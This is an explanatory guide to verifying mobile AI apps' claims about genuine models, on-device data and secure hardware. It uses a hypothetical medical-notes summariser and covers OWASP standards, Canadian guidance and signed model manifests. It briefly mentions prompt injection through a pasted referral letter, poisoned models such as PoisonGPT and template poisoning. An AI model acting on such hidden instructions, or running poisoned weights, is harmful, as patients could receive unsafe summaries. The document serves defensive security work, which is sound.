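# Checking model integrity, data boundaries and secure enclave use in mobile AI apps

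## How AI models run inside mobile apps

An on-device model is a trained AI model that runs on the user's phone. Apps use such models to recognise objects in photos, transcribe speech, translate and, increasingly, write and summarise text. The models work without a connection and cost the publisher nothing per request. Publishers also advertise them as private because they can process the user's data without sending it to a server.

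Publishers of mobile AI apps often claim that the model is genuine, that user data stays on the phone, or that secure hardware protects the sensitive parts. Users cannot confirm these claims by looking at the screen, because a tampered model can still produce fluent text and an app that uploads user data looks the same as one that doesn't. Testers need technical evidence, and where they can find it depends on how the parts of the app fit together.

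A hypothetical app summarises medical notes offline. A doctor dictates or pastes in a consultation note, the app returns a few lines for the patient's file, and the developer promises on the store page that nothing leaves the phone. Researchers have built a similar system. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a platform for psychiatric decision support that runs three small language models on the phone, each using roughly 1 to 2 GB of memory.

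### From the note to the summary

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for on-device AI, divides these systems into four layers: the input interface, the model artifact, the runtime and the underlying hardware isolation.

At the input interface, the app collects the note and converts it into the form the model accepts. For a language model, the app adds an instruction to summarise and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that the model handles as numbers. For an image model, it resizes the picture and rescales the colours. This preprocessing is ordinary app code. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that affected the performance and speed of models in real Android apps by changing only the preprocessing, for instance how the apps resized or rotated images. The model file's hash would still have matched, but a check on the app's own code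 would have detected the change.

A model file holds the weights (the numbers that training produced), the computation graph (the operations to perform with them), and the tokenizer, labels and settings needed to run the model. Some formats pack all of these into one archive. For example, *LiteRT-LM*, a guide to Google's runtime of that name, lists the weights, a tokenizer and settings such as context length inside a single file. When a publisher ships the parts separately, checking only the weights leaves the other parts unchecked. The files are large. Google lists Gemma 4 E2B, one of its open models for phones, at 2.58 GB.

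The runtime is the library that loads the model file, sets aside memory and sends the model's operations to the main processor, the graphics processor or a dedicated AI chip. Google reports that Gemma 4 E2B on a Samsung S26 Ultra takes 1.8 seconds to produce its first token on the main processor and 0.3 seconds on the graphics processor.

Some runtimes also rewrite the model. Apple's *Integrating on-device AI models in your app with Core AI* explains that Core AI, the framework introduced with iOS 27 for developers' own models, first "specialises" a model for the particular phone. An Apple engineer confirmed in the forum thread *Specialized models across OS updates* that the specialised copy works only with the exact system version that produced it. The copy that runs is therefore not byte-for-byte identical to the model the publisher shipped, and it can become outdated. In autumn 2026 a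 developer reported on Apple's forum that when an update changed only the weights of a model compiled ahead of time, the phone kept using the old weights without warning. The post had no reply two weeks later.

Hardware isolation determines which other software could observe the model's computation. The model may run in ordinary memory under the main operating system, entirely inside a hardware-isolated environment (one that the phone's hardware shields from that system), or with only some of its layers inside one. A publisher who writes "secure hardware" could mean any arrangement that uses such an environment, or only that a chip holds an encryption key.

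Finally, the runtime returns tokens, and the app turns them into text, displays the summary and probably saves it. The summary is as sensitive as the note, and so are by-products such as a temporary audio recording or a log line left in by mistake. The data boundary is the declared set of components, stores and recipients within which the feature's data must stay, so it has to account for the summary and all the by-products.

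### Three ways a model reaches the phone

A publisher can bundle the model file in the app package it signs. The model then changes only when the publisher ships a new app version, as Google notes for the bundled models in ML Kit, its toolkit of ready-made AI features. This is the easiest arrangement to check, because each app version comes with a fixed set of model files. However, bundling makes the download larger for everyone, including people who never open the feature, and Apple advises developers to keep large models out of the app and fetch them when the user opts in.

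When an app downloads its model later, control depends on whose server the model comes from. Google Play can deliver models in "AI packs" just after installation or on demand. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* specifies that the packs update together with the app, so the app version still determines the model. In August 2025 Google capped a single pack at 1.5 GB after compression, which a file the size of Gemma 4 E2B would probably exceed. Packs that Apple hosts go through app review, but according to Apple's *Background assets*, the developer can update them without a new version of the app. Apple lists on-device models as one use for such updates, and the app version alone then doesn't identify the model.

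Developers can also host the files themselves, as Apple's *Background Assets* describes. No store reviews the model in that case, so the only check on the file may be the one the app runs just before loading it.

An app may also have more than one approved model. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes five days of building language models into an Android word game. The finished game offers Gemma 4 E2B for phones with at least 8 GB of memory and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B for phones with at least 2 GB. A tester therefore needs a list of approved model files that shows which phones each file is for.

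The operating system can supply the model instead. On iPhones, the Foundation Models framework gives apps access to the same on-device model that powers Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. On Android, a system service called AICore runs Google's Gemini Nano, and apps share one copy of the base model, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. This is convenient for developers but gives them less control. Oliveira rejected AICore for the word game partly because it offers only Gemini Nano. Apple used to let developers attach adapters, small sets of extra weights trained for one app, but a reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* announced that they are no longer supported as of version 27 of Apple's operating systems.

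Apple and Google also decide when the model changes. Apple replaced its model with iOS 26.4 and again with iOS 27, and in *Foundation Models updates* it tells developers to retest their prompts each time. AICore downloads new versions in the background and, according to Google's *About Android AICore*, keeps the old one for up to three days in case the new one fails. When Oliveira copied Google's list of phones on which apps can prompt Gemini Nano directly in May 2026, the Pixel 9 was listed under version 2, but by November Google listed it under version 3. A publisher that had tested medical summaries on that phone in spring could have had a different model writing them by autumn without changing the app.

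This matters for model integrity, which means that the model in use is the one its publisher approved, unaltered and in a permitted version. The publisher of a system model is Apple or Google. The notes app calls an interface and never handles the model file, so it can't hash the file to check it. On Android, it can at least check which version of Gemini Nano is present.

Using a system model does not prove that an app keeps its privacy promise either. Google states that AICore has no direct internet access, isolates each request and stores neither inputs nor outputs. A session write-up from the conference organiser AI Engineer points out that this assurance covers AICore's own processing. The notes app receives the summary and can then store, share or use it in any way. On iPhones, an app's use of the Foundation Models framework no longer shows where the computation happens, because the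 framework now also works with cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, according to Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27*.

### Hashes, signatures and the phone's own defences

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but they don't show who approved the file. An attacker who can replace both the model file and the reference hash stored next to it will pass the comparison.

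To show that it approved a model file, the publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key's owner approved exactly this file. An outdated model with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so the app has to check the version as well. In guidance from July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells organisations to sign models and configuration files and to verify the signatures before loading them.

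iOS and Android confine each app to a sandbox, with its own storage and memory that other apps cannot read unless the system or the app grants access. The notes and any downloaded model file normally live there. The sandbox is no defence against the app's own code, and that includes every advertising or analytics library the developer has added, since these generally run with the app's full access.

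Verified boot protects the operating system that enforces the sandbox. As the phone starts, each piece of startup software checks the signature of the next, beginning from code or a key that the manufacturer fixed in hardware. An altered system fails to start, or the phone shows a warning. These checks do not cover a model file that an app downloads afterwards.

On a rooted (Android) or jailbroken (iPhone) device, someone has gained system privileges that the platform normally withholds. Whoever holds them can read other apps' files and memory and change what their code does as it runs. Some owners root or jailbreak their phones to customise them or to test software. Malware can also gain these privileges through a flaw in the operating system, and the owner may never notice.

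### Who might interfere

Huang and colleagues sort attackers by whether they can reach the inputs, the model file or the running computation. Tests of a publisher's promises also have to consider who the attacker might be, including the people who made the app.

- Someone who supplies inputs. Huang and colleagues consider this attacker less practical, because phone users normally control what goes into the model. That is less reassuring for the notes app. Someone else wrote the referral letter that the doctor pastes in, and instructions hidden in it could steer the summary.
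- Another app on the phone, without special privileges. The sandbox keeps it away from the notes and the model file, so it depends on whatever the notes app exposes, for instance in a shared folder or on the clipboard.
- Malware with system privileges. It can read the note in memory, alter the model after the load-time check has passed, and feed false results to the app's own checks.
- The phone's owner, who can do everything that such malware can, with unlimited time and physical possession of the device.
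- A careless or dishonest developer. The careless one leaves in a library that uploads screen contents. The dishonest one sends the notes out on purpose, or ships a cheaper model than the one advertised. Every signature verifies, because the developer made them.
- A compromised supplier of the pretrained model, a software library or the download server. The developer may sign a tampered model in good faith.

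The owner is a special case because the checks run on hardware that the owner holds. If the notes app hashes its model file and refuses to load a file with an unexpected hash, the owner of a rooted phone can change the comparison so that it always succeeds. Hiding the check deeper in the app only slows the owner down. Stronger evidence requires a key that the owner cannot extract and a verifier outside the phone. Attestation uses both. It is a statement about the state of a device, app or key, signed with a hardware-protected or platform-held key, that a remote server can check. An app that promises to work offline would still need to contact the server at some point, perhaps when it fetches the model.

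An app needs some defence even against its own user, because patients and hospitals also rely on a doctor's summaries and don't hold the phone, though the doctor gains little by corrupting them. Publishers also have a commercial motive, which has shaped the research. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that about a quarter of those on attacks and half of those on defences concerned intellectual property, chiefly theft of the model. Much of that defensive work protects the model from the person holding the phone and does little for a doctor who wants to know whether the notes stay private.

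Attackers can also practise on their own phones. Huang and colleagues rate attacks on the model file as often more practical than attacks through inputs, because anyone can install the app and take it apart. Accessing the model's computation as it runs on someone else's phone is much harder. Testers can also work on their own phones, and many of their methods require a rooted one.

### Three separate questions

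The notes app can fail any one of three separate checks and still pass the other two. The checks are whether the model is genuine, whether the data stays inside the boundary and whether the app uses secure hardware as claimed.

An intruder replaces the model file on the developer's download server, and the app has no load-time check. The new model leaves drug allergies out of its summaries. No note leaves the phone, and the key that encrypts the notes sits in the Secure Enclave, Apple's separate security processor, just as the publisher claims. Monitoring the network would turn up nothing wrong. Comparing the file's hash with the approved one would expose the swap at once. (The approved model might also omit an allergy, by mistake. A genuine model is not necessarily an accurate one.)

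Another version of the app uses the approved model and stores the key correctly, but the developer has added a crash-reporting library that sends the text on the screen, including a patient's summary, to an outside company whenever the app crashes. The model's hash still matches, so checking it doesn't reveal the leak. To find it, a tester has to make the app crash and monitor what data the phone sends.

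A false claim about secure hardware can be harder to detect. The model may be approved and all data may stay on the phone, while the app keeps its encryption key in an ordinary file despite a store page that mentions secure hardware. The app behaves the same wherever the key is stored, so a tester has to examine the key itself. If malware gains system privileges, it can copy a key stored in a file along with the database, and anyone who receives both can read every note on another machine. If the key were in the Secure Enclave, the malware could perhaps decrypt notes while it controlled the phone, but it could not copy the key.

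## What mobile security standards require

A hospital that wants to buy the notes app could ask an independent laboratory to test it first. The laboratory needs an agreed list of requirements, which for mobile apps usually comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that develops free guidance on software security. OWASP recommends its mobile standard for procurement as well as for development and testing.

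OWASP sets out its mobile security requirements in three documents. The Mobile Application Security Verification Standard (MASVS) sets the goals. Its 24 controls, each a sentence with a short explanation, fall into eight groups: storage, cryptography, authentication, network communication, platform interaction, code quality, resilience and privacy. The Mobile Application Security Weakness Enumeration (MASWE) lists the mistakes that make an app miss a goal. The Mobile Application Security Testing Guide (MASTG) explains how to look for those mistakes.

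The profile the customer picks determines how many of the tests a laboratory runs. L1 covers basic security, L2 adds protection for apps that handle sensitive data, and R covers resistance to tampering and reverse engineering. A hospital would probably ask for L2 because its app holds patient records. But the control closest to model integrity is in the resilience group, so an assessment without R may never examine the model file.

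### From a control to a failed test

Suppose again that an intruder has replaced the model on the developer's download server and the app loads it without checking it. The relevant control is MASVS-RESILIENCE-2: "The app implements anti-tampering mechanisms." That sentence alone is too vague to test an app against. OWASP explains, in text that the card game OWASP Cornucopia reprints in *MASVS-RESILIENCE-2*, that the control is meant to prevent "modifications to the original code and resources". Developers use "resources" for the files an app needs besides its code, such as images and sounds, so a bundled model fits that description. It is less clear whether a model downloaded after installation counts as "original".

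OWASP's weakness entry *MASWE-0105*, "Integrity of App Resources Not Verified", lists downloaded resources and resources restored from a backup. In July 2026 the entry was still a placeholder with a one-line description, but it linked to one test for Android and one for iOS.

In OWASP's Android test *MASTG-TEST-0338*, the tester reverse engineers the app and searches its code for places where it reads data from local storage (preferences, files or databases). Near each one, the tester looks for code that would detect tampering, such as a signature check or an HMAC (a checksum that only the holder of a secret key can compute). The app fails if it uses stored data in "security-relevant decisions" without first verifying the data's integrity and authenticity, so an unkeyed hash stored next to the file would not be enough.

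In the notes app, the tester finds the line that opens the model file and sees no verification near it. The app fails if a medical summary counts as a security-relevant decision. OWASP gives authentication, authorisation, access to features, configuration and trust as examples. A model that recognises the doctor's face and unlocks the records would clearly qualify. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could kill a patient, but it doesn't give anyone access, so a tester who follows the wording strictly could pass the app. Treating the model file as "configuration" would make the requirement apply, but that stretches the word.

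The tester must also judge whether the check works against the attackers under consideration. A signature check could be adequate against a compromised download server but useless against the owner of a rooted phone.

OWASP's *MASTG-DEMO-0101* is a worked example in which a small app reads one simple stored preference with an integrity check and another without, so testers can find out whether their tools detect the difference. A publisher who wanted the same assurance for a model would have to write a stricter verification criterion, meaning a requirement stated with the evidence that decides whether an app passes or fails. For the notes app, the criterion could be that the app fails if it loads any part of a model file without verifying the publisher's signature and checking that the version is still permitted. That would remove the argument over what counts as a security decision.

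### What changed in 2026

OWASP released version 2.0 of the testing guide in June 2026. Holguera, in *OWASP Releases MASTG v2.0*, explains that the old guide mixed background, instructions and ways to bypass defences in chapters that could run to hundreds of lines. Holguera co-chairs the OWASP project and works for NowSecure, a company that sells mobile app testing. The new version breaks the chapters into separate entries with stable numbers. Each test has three fixed parts: the steps to carry out, the observation to record, and the evaluation that decides whether the app fails. One chapter on detecting debuggers, for example, became one test in which the tester searches the app's code for the relevant functions and another in which the tester watches them run.

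Each test links to a weakness and each weakness to a control, so both people and software can follow the chain. The search for storage functions in MASTG-TEST-0338 can run automatically, but a person still has to decide which results matter. This contradicts Holguera's claim that testers no longer have to interpret anything.

Counts of the guide's contents vary with what people include. Holguera reports more than 860 entries, 271 of them new in this release, but that total includes demonstrations, techniques and repair advice as well as tests. The menu beside OWASP's *MASTG-APP-0027*, a page about a practice app, lists the site's controls, weaknesses and tests by title. In the week of the release, it contained 190 tests in the new numbering, 108 for Android and 82 for iOS, along with older tests from version 1. A laboratory that advertises full coverage of the guide should be able to account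 for those 190 tests.

The list of weaknesses became stable two months later, when OWASP released MASWE 1.0.0 on 17 August. NowSecure reports that the release reduced 119 draft entries, 89 of them placeholders, to 78 finished ones. Many numbers changed. "Inadequate Permission Management" was MASWE-0117 in the June index and is now MASWE-0066, previously the number for "Insecure Intents". A laboratory report from before August that cites MASWE-0105 therefore uses a draft number, and readers need to know which version the laboratory used.

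### Whether any entry names AI models

None of the 24 controls, 119 draft weaknesses or 190 tests in the June index mentions an AI model in its title. The closest match is a background article, "App Intents and AI Agent Exposure". App Intents are the actions that an iPhone app offers to Siri and other parts of the system. They could matter to the notes app, since patient data could leave the app through an assistant that can open a patient's summary. But the article is about what an AI system can do to an app, not whether the app's own model is genuine.

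MASWE 1.0.0 came after that index. NowSecure says the work on it involved merging near-duplicate entries and giving every entry the same structure, and mentions no new weaknesses related to AI.

Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate AI risks in your app* covers prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in the model's input, and the disclosure of sensitive information, and it links to OWASP's descriptions of both. Both risks exist even when the model is exactly the one its publisher approved.

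### What the general controls cover

Many mobile security controls apply unchanged to an app that runs a model. The summaries are the simplest case, because MASVS-STORAGE-1 requires an app to store sensitive data securely. OWASP Cornucopia's *MASVS-STORAGE-1* adds that this applies wherever the data is stored, so a summary saved in a public folder needs protection too. MASVS-STORAGE-2 covers leaks, for instance through logs and backups, and would apply to the forgotten log line that contains part of a consultation.

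Both storage controls protect the secrecy of data, so they do little for a model that anyone can download from a public website. They would apply if the publisher treated the weights as confidential or if the model had memorised patient records during training. Google's general advice is more useful against tampering. Android Developers' *Sensitive Data Stored in External Storage* recommends an integrity check whenever an app loads data or code from external storage, the part of an Android phone's storage traditionally used for large and shared files. A large model file could easily end up there. This advice applies whether or not the app uses the file to make a security decision.

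*Cryptography.* MASVS-CRYPTO-2, as Fluid Attacks' *OWASP MASVS* reproduces it, requires "key management according to industry best practices". This applies directly to the key that encrypts the notes but doesn't mention secure hardware. The tests in the June index look for problems such as short or hardcoded keys. A tester could also report a key saved in an ordinary file as sensitive data stored without encryption. None of the 190 titles mentions the Secure Enclave, a hardware-isolated environment or attestation, although OWASP has background articles on attesting keys and devices, and the drafts included a weakness called "Device Attestation Not Implemented". An app could therefore pass every cryptography test without showing that its key is stored in the location given on its store page.

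The two network controls require the app to encrypt its traffic and verify that it is connected to the right server. This protects a model download from interference in transit, but not if an intruder has changed the file on the server itself. The controls also don't test whether the app keeps its privacy promise. An app passes even if its crash-reporting library sends a patient's summary to an outside company, as long as the connection is properly encrypted.

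*Code quality.* This group covers outdated software, forced updates, vulnerable components and untrusted input. The runtime that executes the model is an ordinary library, so a tester can find it in the app's software bill of materials (the list of components it contains) and search for known flaws. The model itself may not be on that list. A downloaded model file and the referral letter that the doctor pastes in are both untrusted input. But the tests in this group look for problems such as database injection and unsafe decoding of stored objects, so they can miss altered weights in a well-formed model file. Forced updates help when the model comes inside the app. If the publisher replaces models separately, a tester has to extend the requirement from app versions to model versions.

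MASVS-RESILIENCE-1 requires the app to check that the phone's operating system has not been compromised. OWASP Cornucopia's *MASVS-RESILIENCE-1* explains that secure storage, biometrics and the sandbox all depend on this. A load-time check on the model depends on it too. MASVS-RESILIENCE-4 concerns tools that observe or manipulate an app as it runs. The explanation reprinted in OWASP Cornucopia's *MASVS-RESILIENCE-4* identifies the danger as an attacker modifying the app's code. Model weights in memory are data, not code, so here too a tester has to extend the control to cover them.

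The resilience group also makes it harder for anyone outside the company to check its promises. MASVS-RESILIENCE-3 requires obstacles to reading the app's code, and MASVS-RESILIENCE-4 requires obstacles to watching it run. These obstacles hinder thieves trying to copy the model, but also independent researchers trying to find out where the notes go. A hospital could ask the publisher for a test build without those defences, but it would then need evidence that the test build behaves like the released app.

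Open Security Architecture's *OWASP Mobile Application Security Verification Standard v2.1* has four privacy controls, which cover access to sensitive data, identification of the user, transparency about data collection and use, and the user's control over the data. None of them forbids an app from sending data off the device. On Android, one test checks captured network traffic for undeclared personal data, and two others examine third-party libraries known to handle sensitive user data. No iOS test title mentions personal data in captured traffic. The closest iOS test checks for undeclared contact with known tracking domains.

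These tests look only for "undeclared" traffic, so they can miss a false claim about the notes app. If the publisher lists crash reports in its privacy declaration but promises on the store page that nothing leaves the phone, the traffic will match the declaration, and the tester has to compare it with the store page to find the discrepancy.

Most of these requirements don't apply to a model that comes with the operating system, because the app has no model file to verify. The privacy and storage controls still apply to the summary.

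### Whether a model is just another file

Arguably, OWASP doesn't need to mention models, because a signature check works the same way on model weights as on a font. MASTG-TEST-0338 already covers files of every kind, and Open Security Architecture, a project that maps standards onto one another, links MASVS-RESILIENCE-2 to general requirements for signed components and software integrity. A separate rule for each new file type would make the standard longer and always out of date. NowSecure's *What AppSec Teams Need to Know About App Intents, Siri AI* (2026) calls MASVS an important foundation even as AI brings new kinds of interaction, but adds AI-specific questions, such as what data may leave the app during an AI workflow.

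The usual argument for checking model integrity is that changed weights alter what an app does while its code stays the same. Reviewing the code would therefore not reveal the change. NowSecure's *The OWASP AI LLM Top 10* (2025) cites PoisonGPT, a corrupted language model that could spread fake news while appearing normal, and warns that a healthcare app with a compromised model could give unsafe advice. Its recommendations include verifying model signatures.

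That reply is right about the danger, but other data files can also change behaviour. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of a rule-based safety alarm that no longer sounds in time after someone raises its trigger from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch. Changes to a model are much harder to see. An engineer who opens the alarm's settings can recognise 500 as a mistake, but nobody can tell from looking at billions of weights that a model will omit allergies.

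So the general controls are enough to detect a substituted model file, provided the publisher knows which file it approved. An ordinary signature check will do this without AI-specific cryptography. But someone has to include the model file in the test, and OWASP's material does little to encourage this. A Japanese translation of its background article, *MASTG-KNOW-0029 ファイル完全性チェック (File Integrity Checks)*, extends integrity checks to "important data files", but its list of commonly protected files contains only the Android manifest, the app's compiled code and its native libraries. A developer who protected only those would leave the model open to replacement.

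The general controls also can't show that the approved model was sound. If a supplier corrupted it before the publisher signed it, every later check will still succeed. Detecting the corruption requires testing the model's behaviour, and MASVS contains no such tests.

### OWASP's standard for AI systems

OWASP has a separate standard for AI, the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which it describes as a catalogue of testable requirements for the whole life of an AI system, from collecting training data to retirement. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. They are narrower than the MASVS controls. For example, one requirement is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule", which a tester can check by looking at the schedule and the credentials.

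Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most systems in real use. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, regulated industries and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The notes app processes health data, so it belongs at level 2 or above. A hospital that relied on the app's summaries when prescribing drugs would have a good argument for requiring level 3.

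The chapters to start with for model integrity are those on model lifecycle and change control, deployment security, and the model supply chain. The chapter on model behaviour and output covers whether the approved model does its job safely, which a signature check can't establish. Much of the rest has little to do with an offline summariser, including the chapters on vector databases, systems of cooperating agents, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools.

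No AISVS chapter title mentions phones or other edge devices. OWASP explains how AISVS relates to five other documents, including its web application standard and its list of top risks for language models, but MASVS is not one of them. A mobile publisher therefore has to combine the two standards itself. It can take the app's storage, network and privacy requirements from MASVS and the requirements for the model's origin and approval from AISVS, but it must decide how an AISVS requirement applies on a phone it doesn't own. For example, a company can restrict who replaces a model on its own server, but it can't do the same on a doctor's rooted phone.

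Citations of AISVS should include the version number. OWASP locks the text of each release but warns that requirement numbers may change in the next, and it was already preparing version 1.01. The recommended form is "v1.0-C9.4.3", where the digits after the C give the chapter, section and requirement. Only the locked 1.0 text counts as the current standard, so a contract that demands signed models should use that wording, not an earlier draft's. For each requirement, a companion wiki describes the attacks addressed, the evidence an auditor should collect and how mature the available tools are.

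### Government guidance and industry assessments

The Canadian guidance on edge AI, in effect since 15 July 2026, deals more directly with models on devices. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists "smartphones with on-device assistants" first among edge devices. Besides signatures on models and configuration files, it wants organisations to allow only approved and signed models to run, and to keep a model bill of materials recording each model's origin and version. These measures would stop the outdated model with a valid signature from running, provided that someone removes old versions from the approved list. Where feasible, the Centre also recommends encrypting a model for one specific device, so that a stolen copy cannot be used on another.

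The Centre says organisations should keep verifying a model's integrity after the check at loading and watch for unusual changes in performance. Small and medium-sized organisations should set an alert for changes to a model's version or hash. The Centre advises IT security practitioners to collect model hashes and attestation results from devices and to set rules that flag signs of tampering.

The Centre's advice on data comes closer than anything else in these documents to testing the promise that nothing leaves the phone. The Centre warns that running a model locally does not guarantee privacy, and that many devices ship with cloud services switched on. It therefore advises organisations to map what data the system collects, where it stores it and whether any personal information goes to outside servers, and then to monitor outgoing traffic for unexpected destinations. A hospital that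 followed this advice might well discover the crash-reporting library, because the library would be sending data to a server that was not on the map.

Some of the Centre's monitoring advice is awkward for an app that promises to work offline and keep data on the phone. The Centre recommends that edge devices record confidence levels, errors and decision logs, and store them until a connection is available to send them. A log of a medical summariser's decisions could contain the patient's diagnosis. The publisher could send only hashes, version numbers and error counts, but would still have to change a promise that "nothing leaves the phone" to say that no patient data does.

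The Centre's brief advice on secure hardware is that organisations should use protections such as secure boot, disk encryption and trusted execution environments (hardware-isolated environments built into the device's processor) "where available". It doesn't specify which part of the model or data belongs inside a trusted execution environment, or how to prove that it is there. Its recommendations also aren't pass-or-fail tests. A laboratory would have to turn "monitor outbound traffic" into a procedure that sets out how long to monitor, which actions to perform in the app and what counts as an unexpected destination.

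Industry assessments mostly build on OWASP's documents. The App Defense Alliance, an industry group, runs a Mobile Application Security Assessment that refers to MASVS and MASTG, according to NowSecure. A certificate from such a programme is evidence of sound general security, but like OWASP's documents, it leaves unclear whether an unverified model file counts as a failure, unless the assessor applied additional requirements to the model. A hospital that receives a certificate should ask for the list of tests and check whether they covered the model file.

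The table sets the three promises against the closest requirements.

| Promise | Closest requirement | Evidence it accepts | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is genuine | MASVS-RESILIENCE-2 on code and resources; the Canadian Centre's advice to run only approved, signed models | Code that verifies the integrity and authenticity of stored data before use; a valid signature at loading; a record of approved versions | Whether an unverified summariser fails at all under MASTG; weights altered in memory; a model supplied by the operating system; corruption before the publisher signed |
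| User data stays on the phone | MASVS-STORAGE-2 on leaks; the MASVS privacy controls; the Canadian Centre's advice on mapping data flows and monitoring traffic | No sensitive data in logs or backups; no undeclared personal data in captured traffic (Android); no undeclared contact with known tracking domains (iOS); no unexpected destinations | Transfers that the publisher declares but the store page denies; transfers that happen only in situations the tester didn't trigger, such as a crash |
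| Secure hardware protects sensitive operations | MASVS-CRYPTO-2 on key management; the Canadian Centre's advice to use trusted execution environments where available | Keys of sufficient length; no keys written into the code; no unencrypted key in the app's storage | Whether the key is in secure hardware; whether any of the model's computation runs in a hardware-isolated environment |

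## Integrity of the stored model file

A publisher who says nobody has tampered with its model is making four claims, and each needs its own evidence because any one can be false while the rest are true.

- The bytes are unchanged. The files on the phone are identical to a reference copy, which a comparison of hashes can show.
- The publisher approved them, which only a signature can show.
- The version is permitted. If the publisher of the notes app withdrew a model in March because it confused milligrams with micrograms, no phone should still be running it in November.
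- The accompanying files belong together. The app might load its current weights with the tokenizer from an earlier release. Both files are genuine, but if the numbering of word fragments changed between the two releases, the model receives different words from the ones the doctor wrote.

### An encrypted model can still be replaced

These claims concern a model's integrity, which Huang and colleagues distinguish from its confidentiality, meaning its protection against disclosure or extraction. Anyone can download the weights of Gemma 4 E2B, for example, but an app that uses the model still depends on getting the right weights.

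Encryption mainly keeps the model secret. The app has to decrypt the model before running it, so it needs access to the key. An attacker who extracts the key can encrypt a different model with it, and the app will decrypt that model too. Some forms of encryption add a keyed checksum, which detects changes only by attackers who don't have the key. A signature doesn't have this weakness, because the app holds only the public key. Encryption also doesn't stop an attacker from restoring an older encrypted file, and the attacker can do this without the key.

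*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) is an early survey of model secrecy, though it is easy to mistake for a survey of tampering. The researchers collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. In 602 of those (41%), the models had no protection. The researchers counted only encryption as protection, and inferred it from how random a file's bytes looked, using an entropy threshold of 7.99 out of a maximum of 8. Encryption often failed to keep models secret. By running apps and searching their memory, the researchers recovered 18 different models in decrypted form, and 347 apps used at least one of them.

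The 41% figure is dated because the apps predate language models on phones. It also doesn't measure how many apps would have detected a replaced model, since some of the 602 may have verified a signature on a readable file, and some of the other 866 may have loaded anything that decrypted properly.

### A signed manifest

One signature can support all four claims if the publisher signs a manifest, a list of the files in a release with the hash of each. (The settings file in every Android app is also called a manifest, but is unrelated.) The OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has defined a format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing, in which one signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. NVIDIA uses it to sign every version of the models in its NGC catalogue.

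For the notes app, the process could look like this.

1. *Build.* The publisher fixes the contents of the release: the weights and computation graph, the tokenizer, the labels, the settings and the instruction that the app places before each note. A script computes the SHA-256 hash of each file. It writes the hashes into the manifest, along with the model's name, its version number, and the phones and app versions that may use it.
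2. *Sign.* The publisher signs the manifest with a private key that it keeps away from the download server. An intruder who takes over the server can then replace files but can't sign a new list.
3. *Deliver.* The phone downloads the manifest, the signature and the files into a temporary folder in the app's private storage.
4. *Verify.* The app checks the signature with a public key that is part of its own code. It reads the version number, hashes every file and compares the results with the manifest. It also looks for missing files and for extra ones.
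5. *Load.* If everything matches, the app moves the whole set into place at once and opens those files and no others. It repeats the check each time it loads the model.
6. *Reject.* If anything fails, the app discards the new set and goes on using the previous model, provided that one passes its own check and is still permitted. Otherwise it switches off summaries and tells the doctor. It must not quietly send the note to a cloud model instead, because that would turn an integrity failure into a privacy failure.
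7. *Refuse rollback.* The app rejects any manifest whose version number is below the lowest one it permits, even when the signature and all the hashes are correct.

The instruction belongs on the list because it can change a summary as much as the weights can. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the templates wrapped around a model's input. Publishers often sign only the weights or the packaged program, so the signature doesn't cover the templates, which they keep editing. Signing the entire release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model hubs rarely do this, according to the paper. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also lists prompts among the things organisations should protect from unauthorised change.

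The app must also know whose signature to expect, because a check that accepts any valid signature would accept an attacker's. IBM tells people who verify its Granite models to confirm that the signature belongs to a particular IBM address. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, supplies default settings for signing models but none for verifying them, because no default could be sensible.

Signing a model file is useful only if the recipient verifies the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that NVIDIA signs its models, but whoever runs them on a server still has to set up verification by hand. Mobile developers similarly have to write the check into their apps.

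Rollback protection takes the most thought because the app must keep a record of which versions are too old. If it stores the minimum version in an ordinary file, anyone who can replace the model can probably edit that file too, and restoring an old backup might accidentally reset it. The publisher can instead put the minimum in the app's code, where the app's signature covers it, but must then release an app update to withdraw a model. A signed list on a server is quicker to change, but an offline app won't receive the new list until it connects, and an attacker who blocks the connection can keep a withdrawn model in use.

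The publisher could give the list an expiry date, after which the app stops summarising until it has fetched a new one. For a doctor on a remote visit, that might be worse than running a slightly outdated model. A publisher who promises offline use therefore has to state how long a withdrawn model may keep running. If the publisher wants to return to an earlier model, for instance because the new one turns out worse, it can release the old weights again under a higher version number without breaking the rule.

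### Tests that must end in rejection

To confirm that these checks work, a reviewer has to give the app model files that it should refuse. Watching the approved model load isn't enough, because it would load even without the checks.

| Test | What the reviewer supplies | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| One changed byte | The approved release with a single byte altered in the weights | The app finds the hash mismatch and rejects the release before the model produces any output |
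| Wrong key | An unaltered release that the reviewer has signed with a different key | The app rejects the release although every hash matches |
| Old version | A complete earlier release with its original, valid signature | The app rejects it because the version is below the minimum |
| Swapped tokenizer | The current release with the tokenizer from an earlier signed release | The app rejects the whole set and doesn't mix files from two releases |
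| Missing signature | The approved release without its signature file | The app treats the absence as a failure and doesn't fall back to loading unsigned files |

In every case, the app should also follow the *Reject* step. It should keep using a permitted earlier model or switch the feature off, and it should send no note elsewhere.

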